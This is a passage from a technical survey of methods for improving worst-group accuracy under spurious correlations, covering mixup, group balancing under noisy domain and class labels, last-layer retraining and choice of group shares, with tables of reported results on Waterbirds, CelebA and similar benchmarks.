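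This also suggests why weights might keep their effect in an overparameterized network. Han and colleagues argue that the network always trains on new blends and so cannot simply memorize the minority examples. The formula for ȳ gives a more specific reason. The best prediction on an unmixed example is 0 or 1 whatever the weight, but on a blend of two classes it is ȳ, which depends on the weights. Even a network that fitted every blend perfectly would therefore still reflect the weights. This reason does not apply to cross-domain mixup because both examples have the same label.

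For generalized linear models, Han and colleagues also prove a bound on how much the weighted loss can differ between training data and new data. Mixup acts as a penalty on how much the model's scores vary, and the bound then depends on the number of directions in which the features vary instead of the total number of features. When there are few such directions, the bound can be much tighter than the corresponding one for weighting alone. But it applies to the weighted average loss, so it does not guarantee a low worst-group error.

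### Blending pixels, patches and features

The blending method differs between datasets. Yao and colleagues averaged pixels on CMNIST and Waterbirds. On CelebA they used CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another and weights their labels by the area each image covers. Words cannot be averaged like pixels, so for CivilComments they blended the numerical representations that a pretrained language model computes from the text.

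Within-group mixup gives a rough test of whether the blends are good training examples, since it changes neither the labels nor the group shares. On Waterbirds, it lowered average accuracy from 97.0 to 88.7 percent. On CelebA, with CutMix, average accuracy rose only slightly, from 94.9 to 95.2 percent. If each pair of averages weights the groups in the same way, this suggests that overlaid photographs of birds were poor training examples. The datasets differ in other ways too, so the comparison does not prove that CutMix is better.

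CutMix has its own problem when the background is the spurious feature, because the pasted rectangle may contain a piece of forest but no bird. If the two images come from different classes, the mixed label is then partly "landbird", which trains the model to associate forest with landbirds. If they come from the same class, the label stays the same, but the rectangle may cover the only visible bird.

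Pairing similar examples is one way to avoid bad blends, since a short line between two points is less likely to pass through a region where the label should be different. Navarro, Little and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentation via Subgroup Mixup for Improving Fairness*, pair each example from a small group with its nearest neighbours in another group chosen by the user. That group can differ in class or in a protected attribute such as race. They give each blend the class of the closer original instead of a blended label, and add the blends to the original data.

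In simulations with ten features, Navarro and colleagues made one group, one class or one combination of the two rare. With random forests, their method made predictions fairer and kept or improved accuracy. On records of 20,100 law students, with race as the protected attribute, it was fairer than all the alternatives they tested, with a small loss of accuracy. However, they measured fairness by demographic parity, which requires a model to predict each class equally often for every value of the protected attribute. A model can satisfy this and still have a high WGE. They also did not test plain upsampling of the small groups, so their results don't separate the benefit of blending from that of balancing.

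*Selective Mixup for Debiasing Question Selection in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies selective mixup to tests that choose each question according to a student's earlier answers. The rare groups are correct answers by students who usually answer wrongly, and wrong answers by students who usually answer correctly. The method matches each such student with a similar one whose answers are about half correct, and blends two answers only if both are right or both are wrong. The paper reports better question selection on two datasets. Adding the blends to the original data makes the rare cases both more common and more varied, so the ablation by Teney and colleagues would help separate the two effects here too.

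### Mixing when the groups are already balanced

Yao and colleagues also ran experiments that come closer to isolating the effect of mixing. In some they combined mixup with upweighting, and in others they trained on equal numbers of examples from every group.

| Balancing | Mixing | CMNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upweighting | none | 66.0% | 88.0% | 83.3% | 69.2% |
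| Upweighting | random pairs | 71.8% | 85.6% | 88.0% | 66.1% |
| Upweighting | within groups | 71.6% | 87.1% | 87.8% | 69.3% |
| Equal group counts | none | 73.7% | 88.1% | 86.1% | – |
| Equal group counts | random pairs | 74.3% | 88.2% | 88.9% | – |
| Equal group counts | LISA | 73.2% | 87.1% | 87.2% | – |

With upweighting, within-group mixing gained about 5 points on CMNIST and CelebA but nothing on the other two datasets. On CMNIST, equal group counts without mixing did even better. Mixing there seems to have compensated for a weakness of upweighting, perhaps its tendency to overfit the minority examples, rather than helped the network learn anything it could not learn from balanced data.

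With equal group counts, random pairs did slightly better than no mixing on all three datasets, and LISA did slightly worse on two of them. Once the background no longer predicts the class, the main disadvantage of random pairing is gone, and so is the main reason to pair selectively. The CelebA figures are all whole multiples of 1/180, so they are presumably accuracies on the 180 blond men in the test set, and the gain from random pairs is only five more portraits classified correctly.

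Unmixed training on equal group counts is also a stricter baseline for LISA's original results than upweighting. LISA beat upweighting by 7.3 points on CMNIST, 1.2 on Waterbirds and 6.0 on CelebA. Against the equal-count baseline, it trails by 0.4 points on CMNIST and leads by 1.1 on Waterbirds and 3.2 on CelebA. The CelebA lead is about six portraits, so telling whether mixing helps there would take a larger test set.

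## Wrong or missing group labels

Group balancing and cross-domain mixup both need a domain label for every training example. Cross-domain mixup, for example, can only pair two waterbirds from different backgrounds if the background of each is labeled. But annotators make mistakes, and many datasets have no domain labels.

### How a few wrong labels undo the balancing

Suppose that the two classes are equally common and each minority group makes up 1/64 of the data, as in the worked example of the Gaussian model. Each majority group then makes up 31/64. Now flip every domain label independently with probability 0.1 and leave the class labels alone. The examples labelled "waterbird on land" come from two sources:

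- waterbirds on land that kept their label: 0.9 × 1/64, or 1.41 percent of the data
- waterbirds on water whose label flipped: 0.1 × 31/64, or 4.84 percent of the data

Only 22.5 percent (1.41/6.25) of these examples are actually waterbirds on land. Few labels are wrong, but the majority group is so large that a tenth of it outnumbers the minority group three to one.

Balancing gives each labelled group a quarter of the total weight. Correctly labelled waterbirds on land make up 22.5 percent of their labelled group, so they get 5.63 percent of the total weight. The other waterbirds on land, which are labelled "water", are 0.16 percent of the data and fall in a labelled group that makes up 43.75 percent, so they get another 0.09 percent of the weight. Each true minority group therefore gets 5.7 percent of the weight instead of 25 percent.

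For any minority share π₀ and flip probability p, the labelled minority group has the share

π′ = (1 − p)π₀ + p(½ − π₀)

and balancing gives the true minority group the share

π̃ = (1 − p)π₀ / (4π′) + pπ₀ / (4(½ − π′))

Mislabeled majority examples make the minority group look four times as large as it is, so upweighting gives examples labeled as minority a factor of 4 instead of 16. More than three quarters of these examples belong to the majority.

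Adjusting the group weights cannot fix this. Even if all the weight in a class went to the examples labelled as minority, only 22.5 percent of it would reach true minority examples. Raising that share requires more accurate group labels, or weights that differ between examples with the same group label.

### Equal damage to downsampling and upweighting

*Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* proves that such random flips harm downsampling and upweighting equally. The proof assumes the Gaussian model, except that the groups need only be symmetric around their means. The domain labels are not inputs to the last layer, so training it on the badly balanced data is the same as ordinary training on data whose minority groups have share π̃. Upweighting has the same expected loss as downsampling, so it gives the same layer. ERM does not use domain labels, so the noise does not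 affect it. As p rises from 0 to ½, π̃ falls from ¼ to π₀, and the WGE of both remedies rises until it equals that of ERM.

The table applies these formulas to the earlier example, with ‖Δ_D‖ = 3, ‖Δ_C‖ = 4 and π₀ = 1/64.

| Domain labels flipped | Labelled minority examples that are real | True share of each minority group after balancing | WGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 25% | 6.7% |
| 1% | 76% | 19.0% | 8.6% |
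| 5% | 38% | 9.5% | 15.9% |
| 10% | 22.5% | 5.7% | 25.3% |
| 20% | 11.4% | 3.1% | 40.6% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 1.6% | 55.6% |

Noise in the group labels affects the WGE less than it affects the group shares. At 10 percent noise, the remedies keep about 62 percent of their WGE improvement over ERM, although they move the minority share less than a fifth of the way from 1.6 to 25 percent.

Cross-domain mixup runs into the same problem when it forms pairs. Each pair has one example labelled as minority and one labelled as majority. The two really come from different domains only if both labels are right or both are wrong, which has probability

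0.225 × 0.996 + 0.775 × 0.004 ≈ 0.23

The other 77 percent of pairs share a domain, and nearly all of these blend two majority examples. Blending two waterbirds on water gives another waterbird on water. The true minority share is again 5.7 percent. With a uniform mixing weight, the Gaussian model gives mixup a WGE of 26.3 percent, slightly worse than the 25.3 percent of the other two remedies. The noise therefore also removes the equality in WGE that Welfert and colleagues proved for clean labels.

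*Fairness-Enhancing Data Augmentation Methods for Worst-Group Accuracy* (Welfert, Stromberg and Sankar, 2025) also compares downsampling and upweighting under label noise for Gaussian groups, and checks the results on synthetic and public data.

### Domain noise on five datasets

*Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* also reports experiments with last-layer retraining in which 0 to 20 percent of the domain labels were flipped. The noise affected only the half of the validation set used for retraining. The other half kept its correct labels and was used to choose the settings. Each figure is a mean over ten random draws of the noise, with ten training runs per draw.

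| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Labels flipped | CMNIST | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group downsampling | 0% | 95.7 | 86.1 | 73.2 | 80.7 | 92.1 |
| | 5% | 94.8 | 84.1 | 68.0 | 80.4 | 91.7 |
| | 10% | 94.3 | 83.0 | 65.9 | 81.1 | 92.1 |
| | 20% | 93.2 | 78.8 | 65.3 | 81.3 | 92.4 |
| Group upweighting | 0% | 95.2 | 86.1 | 74.3 | 81.1 | 90.9 |
| | 5% | 94.6 | 82.6 | 69.2 | 81.0 | 91.0 |
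| | 10% | 94.0 | 82.4 | 66.2 | 80.9 | 91.0 |
| | 20% | 93.1 | 78.7 | 65.9 | 80.7 | 90.9 |
| Class downsampling | any | 91.5 | 74.5 | 65.5 | 81.6 | 91.4 |
| RAD-UW | any | 94.1 | 83.5 | 68.5 | 81.6 | 92.5 |
| No balancing | any | 91.8 | 44.3 | 65.5 | 58.6 | 87.4 |

As the theorem predicts, downsampling and upweighting decline at about the same rate. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, noise in the domain labels has almost no effect, because class balancing, which doesn't use those labels, does about as well there as group balancing.

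On MultiNLI, the gain from group balancing disappears when about 10 percent of the group labels are wrong, a much lower noise level than on CelebA. Group sizes partly explain the difference. The MultiNLI validation set has 613 entailment pairs with a negation word and 26,949 without one. If 10 percent of the negation labels are flipped, only 17 percent of the entailment pairs labelled as having a negation word really contain one. With the same noise in CelebA, 36 percent of the people labelled as blond men would still be blond men, because blond women outnumber them by a smaller ratio.

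Under the theorem, worst-group accuracy falls to that of ERM as the domain labels become random, but this assumes equal classes. The classes in CelebA are very unequal, and group balancing still balances them when the domain labels are wrong. The floor for worst-group accuracy should therefore be 74.5 percent, the result with class balancing, rather than 44.3 percent, the result of retraining without balancing. Relative to that floor, 20 percent label noise removes about 60 percent of the gain from domain labels.

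Averaging ten downsampled layers gained 3.2 points on CelebA with clean labels but only 0.4 points with 20 percent label noise, because all ten layers train on the same wrong labels.

How much noise to expect in practice is unclear. The paper cites a study in which up to 40 percent of human class labels were wrong. It describes similar error rates as likely for domain labels but does not measure them.

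### Finding minority examples from a first model's errors

RAD-UW, the method that the paper proposes, needs no domain labels for the retraining data. It works in two steps:

1. Fit a last layer to the unbalanced data with a very strong penalty on the absolute values of the weights. The layer can then use only a few features, which are likely to be the spurious ones. Flag every example that it misclassifies.
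2. Fit a second layer to all the data, multiplying the loss on the flagged examples by a constant.

Replacing the penalty in the first step with a penalty on the squared weights lowered worst-group accuracy from 83.5 to 68.4 percent on CelebA and from 81.6 to 51.2 percent on CivilComments.

According to the paper's abstract, RAD-UW outperforms methods that use domain labels on several datasets when those labels have only 5 percent noise. At that level, it beats both downsampling and upweighting only on Waterbirds and CivilComments, where it also beats them when the labels are perfect. On CelebA, it beats upweighting at 5 percent noise but beats downsampling only once noise reaches 10 percent. RAD-UW still depends on some domain labels, because it uses the clean half of the validation set to choose its penalties and upweighting factor.

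Just Train Twice, the two-network method in the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, relies on the same idea. Its first network trains only briefly, so it learns the background rule but has not yet memorized the exceptions, and its mistakes are mostly minority examples. Kumar (2026) points out in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* that developers usually use group-labelled validation data to decide when to stop training the first network.

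Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) retrains only the last layer. It gives a held-out example i of class y a weight proportional to

exp(−γ p̂ᵢ) / n_y

where p̂ᵢ is the probability that the first model assigns to the correct class, n_y is the number of held-out examples in that class and γ is a tuned constant. With γ = 4, an example to which the model gives a probability of 0.1 counts 30 times as much as an example of the same class with a probability of 0.95. With γ = 0, only the class balancing remains.

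Kumar looked for minority examples after training had converged, when the network classified almost every training example correctly. The idea is that the network fits majority examples by a shared rule but memorizes minority examples individually, so its predictions on them are easier to change. Kumar blurred every Waterbirds training image and flagged those whose predicted class changed. The 462 flagged images included 70.4 percent of all minority images, but only 36.6 percent of those flagged belonged to a minority group. Balancing the flagged and unflagged images within each class raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3 to 80.8 percent, compared with 85.8 percent for balancing with true group labels. These results come from a single training run on one dataset.

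False alarms dilute the minority, as the calculation for wrong labels shows, although Kumar argues that they do little harm because they only give extra weight to majority images. About half of the flagged waterbirds really stand on land, so balancing raises the share of waterbirds on land from 1.2 to about 13 percent. Only a third of the flagged landbirds are really on water, so the share of landbirds on water rises from 3.8 to about 9 percent.

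### Why last-layer retraining works without group labels

Some results have suggested that last-layer retraining needs neither group labels nor balanced groups. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) trained a network on one part of the training data and refitted its last layer on the rest with class balancing. This raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17 percent over class-balanced training on all the data. They called it a "free lunch" because both parts had the same group imbalance and the method used no extra data or labels.

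Hill and colleagues first looked for an explanation in the geometry of the features. Late in training, a network's features for each class can collapse towards the class average, which the majority dominates. Held-out examples would not collapse in this way, so a maximum-margin layer fitted to them might rely less on the background. They tested each part of this explanation in 2025:

- The features did not collapse, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps.
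- The retrained layer had not reached the maximum-margin classifier after ten times the usual number of steps.
- A group's smallest margin on the held-out data was only weakly related to its test accuracy. On Waterbirds the correlations were below 0.3, and on CivilComments they were close to zero.

The correlations come from only three random seeds, so the slow convergence is the stronger evidence. The slow convergence also limits how well maximum-margin theory can explain last-layer retraining at normal training lengths.

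Hill and colleagues instead favored the explanation described earlier, that the held-out data had better group balance, and used it to account for the 2023 results without assuming an unexplained benefit from retraining. On CelebA and CivilComments, the baseline used class upsampling on the whole network, which is prone to collapse on these datasets, so retraining had a lot of room to improve on it. On Waterbirds, the retraining data came from the better-balanced validation set.

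The same explanation fits AFR, which gives more weight to examples that the first model gets wrong and so makes the groups more equal without using group labels. Hill and colleagues therefore expect last-layer methods without group labels to do no better than retraining on truly group-balanced data. The RAD-UW results are close to this expectation. Where RAD-UW beat the better of the two group-balancing methods with clean labels, the margin was half a point or less.

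### Balancing the wrong attribute

Correct group labels do not help if they describe an attribute that is not causing the errors. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chest X-ray model that was more accurate for one sex. Balancing the sexes in the training data did not close the gap. Later work found that the model was predicting disease from chest drains and ECG wires, which were not equally common in men and women. Once researchers balanced the test data for these objects, the model was equally accurate for both sexes.

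They recreated this situation in four image and text datasets. In the X-ray version, the class is whether the patient has fluid around the lungs, the misleading attribute is a pacemaker, and the second attribute is sex. The pacemaker matches the class in 95 percent of one sex's images and 80 percent of the other's. The test data have no such correlation.

The table shows accuracy on the less accurate of the two subgroups defined by the second attribute, averaged over resampling and group DRO.

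| Groups used for balancing | Lower subgroup accuracy | Gap between subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Second attribute (sex in the X-ray data) | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Second attribute and class | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| Misleading attribute and class | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| All three | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

In the X-ray example, the best way to reduce the gap between the sexes was therefore to balance pacemakers and disease, with or without also balancing sex. In the training data, pacemaker status conflicts with the disease label in 12.5 percent of examples. Balancing by sex alone doesn't change this share, because the sexes are already equally common. Balancing by pacemaker and disease raises it to 50 percent, but 80 percent of the conflicting examples still come from one sex. Balancing all eight combinations of pacemaker, disease and sex also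 makes the sexes equally common among the conflicting examples.

Alloula and colleagues report that grouping by the second attribute alone gave worse results than ordinary training in 10 of 16 experiments. These experiments included two methods that change the model rather than the sampling. For resampling, the group shares cannot explain the worse results because they did not change. Alloula and colleagues suspect that the methods train slightly worse than ordinary training on the same distribution. Splitting the correct groups further did no harm, so when developers are unsure which of several attributes matters, combining them is safer than choosing one.

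They also tested wrong group labels. Resampling and group DRO got worse once the noise exceeded 10 percent, but still beat ordinary training at 50 percent. In the theorem, by contrast, flipping half of the domain labels removes all benefit. The noise in their tests was probably milder, because the distances from balance that they report for 50 percent noise are much smaller than such flips would produce. Their minority groups were also four times as common as in the 1/64 example. With groups of that size, flipping 10 percent of the labels would still leave each true minority group with a 14 percent share after balancing.

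### When the class labels are wrong

Wrong class labels cause more trouble than wrong domain labels because they corrupt both the groups and the target that the model learns. If 10 percent of the class labels in Waterbirds were flipped, about 350 landbirds on land would be labelled as waterbirds. Only about 50 actual waterbirds on land would keep their label, so 87 percent of the images labelled as waterbirds on land would show landbirds.

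Methods that look for a model's errors have the same problem, since a model that has learned the correct pattern will misclassify a mislabelled example. In this case, about 455 majority images would be mislabelled, compared with 240 minority images in the whole training set. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) propose using the labels of nearby examples in feature space to correct wrong labels before last-layer retraining.

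Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, avoid using errors altogether. Their method, POTER, gives more weight to training examples that resemble known minority examples:

1. Build a reference set from validation examples with correct class and group labels, mostly or entirely from the minority groups.
2. Within each labelled class, find the cheapest way to move the training examples onto the reference examples. The cost of a move is the squared distance between their features in a pretrained network.
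3. Give each training example i a score fᵢ, which measures how much the total cost would rise if that example counted for more. Examples close to the reference set have low scores.
4. Train one network with weights proportional to exp(−fᵢ/τ), where a smaller τ concentrates the weight on fewer examples.

When a landbird on land is mislabelled "waterbird", the method compares it with real waterbirds on land. They share a background, but Jo and colleagues find that their features still differ enough to give the mislabelled bird a low weight. The weights also vary within groups. For example, a waterbird on water gets more weight if the picture includes some land than if it shows only open water. Because of this variation, the method can avoid the limit on group weights described earlier.

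They flipped training labels at random and compared POTER with three other methods. KNN-RAD is the neighbour-based correction of Stromberg and colleagues.

| Worst-group accuracy | Class labels flipped | Group DRO | AFR | KNN-RAD | POTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0% | 90.6% | 88.3% | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| | 10% | 72.9% | 58.7% | 82.4% | 89.4% |
| | 30% | 52.2% | 52.9% | 68.9% | 85.3% |
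| CelebA | 0% | 89.3% | 80.9% | 83.9% | 90.4% |
| | 10% | 66.9% | 69.4% | 80.0% | 87.6% |
| | 30% | 54.8% | 58.8% | 70.2% | 78.2% |

Group DRO lost 18 to 22 points at 10 percent noise, even with correct domain labels for all the training data, because it shifts weight towards the groups with the highest loss, and mislabelled examples raise a group's loss.

In a harder test, Jo and colleagues flipped labels only in the minority groups. When the noise rose from 10 to 60 percent, KNN-RAD fell from 88.1 to 7.5 percent on Waterbirds, presumably because most of a minority image's neighbours then had the wrong label too. At 60 percent noise, POTER still reached 78.3 percent.

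POTER's advantage depends on its clean reference set. The Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. A developer with those images could also refit the last layer on them, as Kirichenko and colleagues do. The label-noise experiments do not compare POTER with this method or with plain downsampling or upweighting, so they do not establish how much of the gain comes from optimal transport and how much from access to clean minority examples.

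## Whether equal group shares are the right target

Correct group labels don't determine what share each group should have. Downsampling and upweighting normally make the shares equal, so training minimizes the average of the group losses rather than the largest. A model can lower that average by making more errors in a hard group and fewer in an easy one. Equal shares therefore don't always give the lowest worst-group error, as the Gaussian example with shifts at 60 degrees shows.

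### One hard group and one easy group

Suppose a model gives each bird one score and predicts "waterbird" if the score is above a threshold. Landbird scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Waterbird scores have mean 4.5 and standard deviation 2, so waterbirds are the harder group. The background does not affect the score, so there are only two groups. With unlimited data, training finds the threshold with the lowest error on the training mix.

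| Share of waterbirds in training | Threshold | Landbird error | Waterbird error | WGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.82 | 0.2% | 20.1% | 20.1% |
| 50% | 1.79 | 3.6% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| 67% | 1.50 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 80% | 1.17 | 12.0% | 4.8% | 12.0% |

Equal shares give the lowest average of the two errors, 6.2 percent, but WGE is lowest when waterbirds make up two thirds of the data. That share puts the threshold 1.5 standard deviations from each mean. Waterbird scores vary twice as much as landbird scores, so a small shift of the threshold from that point changes the waterbird error half as much as the landbird error. Waterbirds therefore need twice the weight to keep the threshold there.

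The general problem is to find the model f that solves

min over f of max over λ of Σ λ_g L_g(f)

where L_g is the loss on group g and the weights λ_g are nonnegative and add up to 1. Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026), in *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, use this form to train models with a privacy guarantee, and their method draws more of each batch from harder groups. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, note that if the loss is convex in the model's parameters, the solution also minimizes an ordinary loss with fixed group weights. Those weights are equal in symmetric cases but not in general. For deep networks, whose loss is not convex, fixed weights with this property need not exist.

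Upweighting a group cannot remove errors caused by noisy labels or uninformative features. *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* (2024) concludes that when groups differ greatly in difficulty, adding examples from the harder group may not close the gap between them.

### How many examples each group needs

A developer who collects new data can choose each group's number of examples independently of its weight. Rolf and colleagues prove that, for fixed weights, the estimated loss has the lowest variance when each group's number of examples is proportional to its weight times the standard deviation of its loss. If two groups have equal weight and one has twice the other's standard deviation, two thirds of the examples should come from the group with the larger standard deviation. This lowers the variance by only 10 percent compared with taking equal numbers from both.

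Rolf and colleagues also model how a group's loss falls as the dataset grows:

loss of group g ≈ σ_g² / n_g^p + τ_g² / n^q + δ_g

The first term depends on the group's own n_g examples, the second on all n examples, and δ_g is the loss that remains with unlimited data. If group g makes up a share γ_g of the population, the average loss is lowest when its share of the training data is proportional to

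(γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1))

With p = 1 and equal σ_g, a group that makes up 10 percent of the population should make up 25 percent of the training data. Overrepresenting a small group can therefore lower even the average loss.

Minimizing the largest loss gives a different answer. If the groups differ only in σ_g, their losses are equal when n_g is proportional to σ_g^(2/p). A group with twice the σ_g² needs twice as many examples if p = 1 and four times as many if p = ½. The values of p estimated for an image dataset of animals and vehicles are close to ½. If the groups differ in δ_g, it may be impossible to make their losses equal with any number of examples.

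Rolf and colleagues tested this by predicting ratings from book reviews in two genres. They fitted the law to 2,500 reviews per genre and used it to choose the shares for new training sets of 5,000 to 40,000 reviews. At every size, these shares gave a lower worst-genre loss than equal shares did, on average over ten trials. But the recommended share of one genre ranged from 0.02 to 4 percent for the smallest sets, and from 0.002 to 82 percent for the largest. A single pilot sample was therefore a poor guide to the right shares for a much larger dataset.

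Across their five datasets, the average loss changed little over the middle range of group shares, though each group's loss could change considerably. On the animal and vehicle images, the average loss rose sharply only when animals made up less than 10 percent or more than 80 percent of the training set.

### Unequal mixes that come close to balance

In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate how much accuracy depends on the exact group shares. Like Welfert and colleagues, they use Gaussian groups with a shared covariance. Some features depend only on the class and others only on the domain, so the class and domain shifts are orthogonal. Three parameters describe the mix of the four groups: the share of one class and, for each class, the proportion of examples whose domain matches the class.

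The classifier is the linear one with the highest accuracy on the training mix. Its accuracy on a group is

Φ( (m₁ + sτm₂ + yb) / √(m₁ + τ²m₂) )

Here m₁ and m₂ measure how easily the features reveal the class and the domain, τ is the relative weight on the domain, and b is the intercept. The class y is 1 or −1, and s is 1 if domain and class match and −1 if they conflict. (This is the form in the paper's appendix. The formula in the main text has a sign error for class −1.)

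Pan and colleagues measure success by adjusted accuracy, the mean of the four group accuracies. With m₁ = m₂ = 2, they calculated it for 117,649 (49³) mixes. The balanced mix scored 0.921, and the 90th percentile was 0.918. About a tenth of the mixes therefore had an adjusted accuracy within 0.3 percentage points of the balanced mix's.

In this model, no mix of groups can beat equal shares. Adjusted accuracy is accuracy on balanced data, which training on balanced data maximizes. Equal shares also give the lowest possible WGE, because all four groups then have the same error. No group here is harder than the others, so we can use the model to work out how precisely to balance the groups, but not whether a hard group should get more than an equal share.

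Some unequal group mixes do exactly as well as equal shares. Setting τ and b to zero in the classifier's equations shows that this happens whenever the classes are equally common and have the same mix of domains, even if some domains are more common than others. For example, a downsampled CelebA training set could contain 1,387 men and 22,880 women of each hair colour. Gender would not predict hair colour, and the set would have 48,534 portraits instead of the 5,548 that equal groups allow.

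Maximum-margin theory gives no reason to expect a tilted boundary for this set either. Within each gender, the two hair colours have the same number of examples, so their most extreme examples should extend about equally far towards the boundary. But exact equality assumes orthogonal shifts and unlimited data.

### Choosing which group to add

Pan and colleagues use the formula to decide which examples to collect next:

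1. Train an ordinary model and measure its accuracy on each of the four groups.
2. Find the values of m₁, m₂, τ and b that reproduce these accuracies.
3. Calculate how adjusted accuracy changes with each of the three parameters of the mix. These derivatives form a gradient.
4. Move the mix a small step along the gradient, add or remove examples to match, and repeat from step 3 without retraining.

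They compared this gradient rule with moving straight towards balance on versions of Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and UrbanCars (cars pasted onto city or country backgrounds), fine-tuning ResNet-50 on the images and BERT on the text. They tested three starting mixes per dataset, and the gradient rule had higher worst-group accuracy after 15 steps in all 12 comparisons, by 1.4 to 12.2 points.

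They chose these starting mixes because the theory predicted a large difference between the two routes, and one class made up at least 86 percent of the data in each. The routes also often ended at similar accuracy. The gains therefore show how quickly a limited labelling budget helps, not that the final mix is better than a balanced one.

A separate experiment trained models on 343 mixes for each of four datasets and, on all four, found unbalanced mixes that matched or beat the balanced one. On Waterbirds, the best tenth of mixes had adjusted accuracies of 95.9 to 96.6 percent, compared with 95.3 percent for the balanced mix. Picking the best of many single runs exaggerates these differences. When Pan and colleagues trained a vision transformer on the mixes that had worked best for ResNet-50, accuracies ran from 95.8 to 97.3 percent, a range that included the balanced mix's 96.1 percent.

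They also used the rule to set the target for resampling. The table shows one strongly unbalanced version of Waterbirds, with the two backgrounds labelled A and B.

| Training set | Class 1, A | Class 1, B | Class 2, A | Class 2, B | Adjusted accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,124 | 28 | 6,404 | 1,444 | 76.6% | 37.6% |
| Upsampling, equal groups | 6,404 | 6,404 | 6,404 | 6,404 | 76.8% | 36.6% |
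| Upsampling, gradient rule | 5,799 | 857 | 6,404 | 811 | 82.1% | 54.1% |
| Downsampling, equal groups | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 | 77.7% | 83.7% |
| Downsampling, gradient rule | 190 | 28 | 209 | 27 | 90.1% | 84.8% |

The gradient rule nearly equalizes the classes and gives them almost the same mix of backgrounds, with 87 percent of class 1 and 89 percent of class 2 on background A. This is close to the exact ties described above. The rule's advantage probably comes from repeating rare images less and discarding fewer images. Equal upsampling repeats each of the 28 rarest images about 229 times, compared with about 31 times under the gradient rule. In downsampling, the rule keeps 454 images instead of 112.

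The row for downsampling to equal groups must contain an error, because the worst group's accuracy cannot exceed the average over groups. The size of the improvement from downsampling with the gradient rule is therefore uncertain.

Pan and colleagues changed only the group shares in the second stage of four last-layer retraining methods, keeping the number of examples fixed. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the resulting unequal shares preserved worst-group accuracy for Deep Feature Reweighting and for SELF, which selects examples on which two models disagree. They preserved or improved it for AFR and for group-robust sample reweighting (GSR), which learns its own weights.

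### Learning a weight for each example

Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, introduced GSR. It uses group labels to judge the weights rather than to set them:

1. Train a network by ERM on about 90 percent of the training set.
2. Fit a new last layer to the other 10 percent, initially with equal weights and always with a penalty on the squared size of the layer's weights.
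3. Measure the new layer's loss on each group in a target set, which is half of the group-labelled validation set.
4. Estimate how changing each training example's weight would affect these losses. Increase the weights of examples that would help the groups with high losses and decrease the weights of those that would harm them, but never below zero.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the layer that does best on the worst group in the other half of the validation set.

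Step 4 uses an influence function, which estimates the effect of a small change in one weight without refitting the layer. The rate at which the target loss L changes with the weight of example i is

−∇Lᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

where ∇L and ∇ℓᵢ are the gradients of the target loss and of that example's loss. The matrix H contains the second derivatives of the weighted training loss. A negative result means that more weight on the example would reduce the target loss. For a whole network H would be enormous, but for a last layer it is small enough to invert. The penalty also ensures that the layer has a unique best fit, which the formula requires.

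| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% | 81.5% |
| GSR | 92.9% | 87.0% | 78.5% | 71.7% | 82.5% |
| GSR without H | 87.5% | 86.3% | 74.7% | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Most of GSR's gain over Deep Feature Reweighting, which balances the groups exactly, comes from MultiNLI. Group DRO, which like GSR departs from equal shares, also did well on MultiNLI in Idrissi and colleagues' comparison.

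In the best GSR models, minority groups gained weight and the majority groups with the clearest spurious correlation lost it, but the groups ended with unequal total weights. Weights varied widely within groups too. The two methods also use different data to refit the last layer, so the comparison cannot show how much the unequal totals contributed. Qiao and colleagues report that GSR lowers average accuracy.

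POTER, the optimal-transport method for noisy labels, also gives groups unequal total weights. On clean CelebA data, Jo and colleagues report mean weights of 12.68 for blond men, 2.41 for blond women, 0.93 for non-blond women and 0.35 for non-blond men. Multiplied by group size, these give blond men about 11 percent of the total weight and non-blond women 41 percent, yet worst-group accuracy was 90.4 percent. Blond men therefore do not need a quarter of the weight for worst-group accuracy on CelebA to be high, at least when the weights also favour particular images within each group.

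### When changing the shares is not enough

Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, examine when removing the correlation between class and domain is enough to make a model ignore the domain. They prove that it is enough if two conditions hold in the original data:

- Within each class, the core features have the same distribution in every domain. For example, waterbirds look the same on land and on water.
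- Within each domain, the remaining features carry no information about the class or the core features. For example, among pictures taken on land, the scenery is unrelated to the bird.

In the first of four test cases, images of digits had a coloured patch that correlated with the class, and both conditions held. Balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 38.0 to 83.6 percent.

In the second case, a review's text influenced its helpfulness rating, so the label depended on the features rather than the other way round. Group balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 9.2 percent under class balancing to 39.9 percent, but accuracy on the model's own training distribution fell from 65.8 to 57.4 percent.

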